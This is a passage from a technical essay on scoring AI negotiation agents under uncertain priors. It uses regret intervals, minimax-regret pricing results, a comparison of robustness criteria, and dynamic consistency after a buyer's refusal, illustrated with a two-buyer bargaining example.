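An evaluator can report the lowest and highest regret as an interval. After the refusal, the interval is 0 to 6.7 for conceding, 0 to 26.7 for holding and 12 to 33.3 for asking 80. Because the last interval excludes zero, asking 80 is a mistake whichever prior in the set is right.

Only better evidence about the buyers will shrink the range of scores across the set of priors. The range isn't a confidence interval, so running more negotiations with the model won't shrink it. The evaluator should also give a confidence interval for the estimate at each corner of the set, to account for sampling error.

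An evaluator who claims that a model gave in needs the lower end of the range to be above zero, while one who certifies a model as safe to use needs the upper end to be small. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) takes the second approach to pricing algorithms suspected of collusion. Its audit tests whether a seller's "pessimistic" regret, the highest regret compatible with the observed data, is low. The uncertainty comes from gaps in the data rather than a set of priors, but the burden of proof is the same.

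Models can be ranked only where every prior in the set produces the same order. The table compares three complete policies for *h* between 0.5 and 0.8, assuming that bluffers refuse every first price above 60.

| Policy | Average earnings if *h* is 0.5 | Average earnings if *h* is 0.8 | Regret interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at once | 60 | 60 | 5.5 to 16 |
| 100, then 60 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 0 to 3.6 |
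| 100 twice | 47.5 | 76 | 0 to 18 |

Asking 100 and then 60 beats asking 60 at once under every prior in the set, so it ranks higher. Asking 100 twice can't be ranked against either of the others, because it earns the least at one end of the set and the most at the other. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided.

One policy can be better than another even when their regret intervals overlap. If one seller always earned 2 more than another, it would be better, although their regret intervals might be 3.5 to 14 and 5.5 to 16. The evaluator therefore has to compare the policies' earnings under each prior in the set. For fixed policies, checking the corners of the set is enough because the difference in earnings is linear in the prior.

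In Liang and Xu's supply-chain test, for example, the OpenAI and Google sellers both rank above the Qwen sellers at all three stated priors, but neither clearly ranks above the other.

### When only the range is known

Sometimes the evaluator can justify only a range for the buyer's limit. Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, solved this case for a seller who makes a single offer and minimises regret.

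Suppose the buyer's limit can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller who fixes a price *p* has a regret of 1 − *p* if the limit is 1, and almost *p* if the limit is just below the price. The fixed price that minimizes worst-case regret is therefore 1/2, which gives a worst-case regret of 1/2.

A random price does better. The seller draws it from between 1/*e* (about 0.37) and 1, with probability density 1/*p*. Against a buyer with a limit *v* in that range, it earns on average

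$$\int_{1/e}^{v} p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\,dp = v-\frac{1}{e}$$

A seller who knew the limit would earn *v*, so the regret is 1/*e* for any limit of at least 1/*e*. A buyer with a lower limit never buys, but the seller loses less than 1/*e* by missing that sale.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) constructs the hardest population of buyers to show that no rule can do better. In this population, the chance that a buyer can pay *p* is 1/(*ep*) for every price from 1/*e* to 1, so each of those prices earns 1/*e* on average and no price earns more. The buyers' average limit is 2/*e*, so every seller earns on average at least 1/*e* less than one who knows each buyer's limit.

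Knowing a lower bound on the buyer's limit can reduce the seller's worst-case regret. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023), in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, credit Bergemann and Schlag with the solution for any range of limits. If the limit is between 0 and 100, the smallest worst-case regret is 36.8. If it is between 60 and 100, the seller should ask 60 with probability 0.49 and otherwise draw a higher price, which reduces the worst-case regret to 30.6.

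Both figures compare the seller with somebody who knows the buyer's exact limit. The set includes priors that put all their probability on one limit, and an ideal observer with such a prior already knows the limit. *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2025) finds the same pattern for a bidder who knows nothing about rival bids. Its benchmark is a bidder who knows only the distribution of the highest rival bid, but the worst-case distribution always puts all its probability on one bid. Minimax regret over a very wide set of priors is therefore close to grading in hindsight.

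Their results also weaken the case for demanding random prices. If a bidder's valuation varies continuously from one auction to the next, the best robust strategy is a fixed bid for each valuation, because the variation in valuations already provides the protection that randomising would.

A milder kind of ignorance is to trust a prior only approximately. *Robust monopoly pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2011) considers a seller who knows that demand is close to a given model. The robust price is lower than the ordinary one under both maximin and minimax regret, so a robust baseline would probably not penalise some concessions that a single-prior baseline would. In the working-paper version, maximin gives one fixed price, while minimax regret always gives a random one.

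### The choice of robustness criterion

The three robust criteria lead to very different recommendations when the range of limits is wide. Hartline's formulas give these results for a limit between 1 and 100.

| Criterion | Price | Lowest average earnings | Lowest share of the best possible earnings | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin earnings | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Maximin ratio | Random, 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82.2 |
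| Minimax regret | Random, 36.8 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 36.8 |

The maximin seller sets a price low enough for the poorest buyer, so everyone else pays far less than they would be willing to. The minimax-regret seller ignores poor buyers because missing a sale to them loses little revenue.

Hartline prefers the ratio when the stakes can be of any size, since it gives a useful guarantee for both cheap and expensive goods. Critics object that adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio. Hartline replies that no trade is a natural zero. This zero also suits a negotiation without a fallback. If a seller has a fallback, the evaluator can measure gains above it.

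Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) tested how badly a policy chosen by one criterion can do on the others in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*. In their main case, the seller knows the highest possible limit and the average limit. Each score is a percentage of the best achievable on that criterion, and the table gives the lowest score over a wide range of possible averages. A regret score of 58% means the policy's worst-case regret is 1.7 times the minimum.

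| Policy chosen for | Score on worst-case earnings | Score on worst-case regret | Score on worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case earnings | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Worst-case regret | 45% | 100% | 44% |
| Worst-case ratio | 68% | 93% | 100% |
| All three together | At least 92% | At least 92% | At least 92% |

The compromise policy was computed with a series of linear programs. Each one checks whether any randomized price reaches a given percentage on all three criteria at once, and the percentage is then raised or lowered until the highest possible one is found.

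The compromise is attractive for a bargaining evaluator because a model can't lose many points just for following a different robust criterion from the evaluator's. But it depends on the seller knowing the average limit. When the seller knows only the lowest and highest limits, the guarantee falls to 58%, which is still higher than the 33% guaranteed by the best of the three single-criterion policies.

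### Plans that change after a refusal

All these pricing results apply to a single offer. Over several rounds, a plan that is robust at the start may stop being robust once the seller learns something, even if nothing unexpected happens.

In the two-buyer example, the holding probability that minimizes worst-case regret changes after a refusal. Before the first offer, with *h* between 0.5 and 0.8, the best plan by this criterion is to ask 100 and, if refused, hold with probability 1/6, which gives a worst-case regret of 3. Applying the same criterion after the refusal gives a holding probability of 1/5.

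The two answers differ because a refusal is more likely if *h* is 0.5 (75%) than if it is 0.8 (60%). At the start, this gives extra weight to the losses from holding when *h* is 0.5. After the refusal, the seller updates each prior separately and the extra weight disappears. An evaluator who scores whole policies and one who scores individual moves would therefore expect slightly different behaviour from the same model.

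*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives a starker example for worst-case utility. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, of which between 15 and 45 are blue. One bet pays if the ball drawn is red or green, and the other pays if it is blue or green. The first bet's chance of winning could be as low as 1/2, while the second's is exactly 2/3, so a cautious person picks the second.

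Then the person learns that the ball isn't green. The first bet now wins on red, with a probability of at least 30/75, or 0.4. The second wins on blue, with a probability that may be only 15/45, or 0.33, so the person now prefers the first bet. If the ball had been green, both bets would have paid. So the person chose the second bet knowing that it would not be the better one whether or not the ball was green.

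Epstein and Schneider prove that worst-case preferences avoid reversals after news arrives if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the person updates every prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with other priors' beliefs after that news always gives a prior that is also in the set.

The bargaining set isn't rectangular. It pairs a 75% chance of refusal only with a posterior of 1/3 that the buyer can pay 100, and a 60% chance only with a posterior of 2/3. A rectangular set would also have to pair 75% with 2/3. Out of 100 buyers, 75 would then refuse, including 50 who could pay 100, and the 25 who accept could pay it too. Two thirds of the 75 buyers who could pay 100 would therefore be bluffing. Pairing 60% with 1/3, which a rectangular set would also require, implies a bluffing rate of one third.

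Enlarging the set in this way solves the problem here, because the seller should then hold with probability 1/5 both before and after the refusal. But it treats the bluffing rate as uncertain, although the evaluator knows it is one half. The enlarged set for the urn likewise treats the number of red balls as uncertain, and it reverses the sensible first choice. Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency over time may be too strong a requirement in some settings. An evaluator who knows the simulator's rules has good reason to keep the smaller set and to state when they calculated the robust policy.

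Another remedy is to assume the worst case will be chosen afresh in every round. Libgober and Mu (2022), in *Coasian Dynamics under Informational Robustness*, apply this assumption to a seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer who is still learning how much they value the item. In round 2, the seller may fear that the buyer will learn their exact value in round 10, because that gives the buyer a reason to wait. But in round 10, full learning is no longer the worst case, because the seller would do worse if buyers who value the item slightly above the price stayed unsure and refused.

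In Libgober and Mu's model, the seller expects the buyer to receive, in each round, the information that hurts the seller most from then on. With one round left and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the worst information tells the buyer only whether its value is above twice the price. A buyer below that point expects the item to be worth exactly the price and refuses. The seller's best price is therefore 1/4, down from 1/2 when the buyer knows its value. Over several rounds, if even the lowest value is above the seller's cost, the price falls as it does in the standard theory for buyers who know their values, but with an adjusted distribution of values.

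The timing of the worst case also matters when the evaluator is unsure how informative a refusal is. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who must judge which of two equally likely states is true from signals of unknown quality. If the person sees one signal, whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, the belief that minimises worst-case regret assigns a probability of 3/4 to the state the signal indicates. Under maximin, the person would ignore the signal, because in the worst case it is useless.

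Che and colleagues fix the rule for interpreting signals before any arrive. If the worst case could change to suit each set of signals, collecting more of them wouldn't lower the worst-case regret. Even a person using the fixed rule draws weaker conclusions from a large sample than someone who knows how good the signals are. A model that reacts less to repeated refusals than Bayes' rule requires may therefore be reacting sensibly if nobody has told it how often buyers bluff.

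### How wide the set should be

The obvious objection to a set of priors is that, if the set is wide enough, every concession is consistent with some prior in it. The next table shows how far this is true in the last round of the two-buyer example.

| Evidence about past buyers | Range of *h* | Admissible prices | Regret of 60 | Regret of 100 | Regret of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 of 400 could pay 100 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 | 0 | 6.2 to 17.1 | 16.9 to 25.7 |
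| 26 of 40 could pay 100 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 and 100 | 0 to 6.7 | 0 to 26.7 | 12 to 33.3 |
| None | 0 to 1 | 60 and 100 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 60 | 12 to 60 |

With no evidence about *h*, the evaluator can't fault either conceding or holding, but asking 80 still costs at least 12. This result depends on the limit having only two possible values. If the limit could be any price up to 100 and every prior were allowed, each of those prices would be admissible. For example, 73 is the best price under a prior that puts all its probability on a limit of 73.

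Narrowing the set without evidence hides how much the score depends on the evaluator's choice. An evaluator who assumes that *h* is 0.74 will call holding a mistake, and one who assumes 0.76 will call conceding a mistake, though records of 40 buyers can't distinguish the two values. The evaluator also chooses the confidence level, and a 99% interval, from about 0.46 to 0.84, would roughly double the worst-case regret of conceding, to 13. So the evaluator should say where the set came from and show how the score changes as the set widens.

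An evaluator who allows a wide set of priors can still detect inconsistent behaviour by looking at several negotiations together. Suppose *h* may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and each refusal is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. With one offer left, a model cuts to 60 for a buyer who has refused once but holds at 100 for a buyer who has refused twice. The cut is right only if *h* is at most 0.75, and holding is right only if *h* is at least 0.86. Each move is admissible by itself, but no single prior supports both, and their combined expected loss is at least 15 whatever *h* is.
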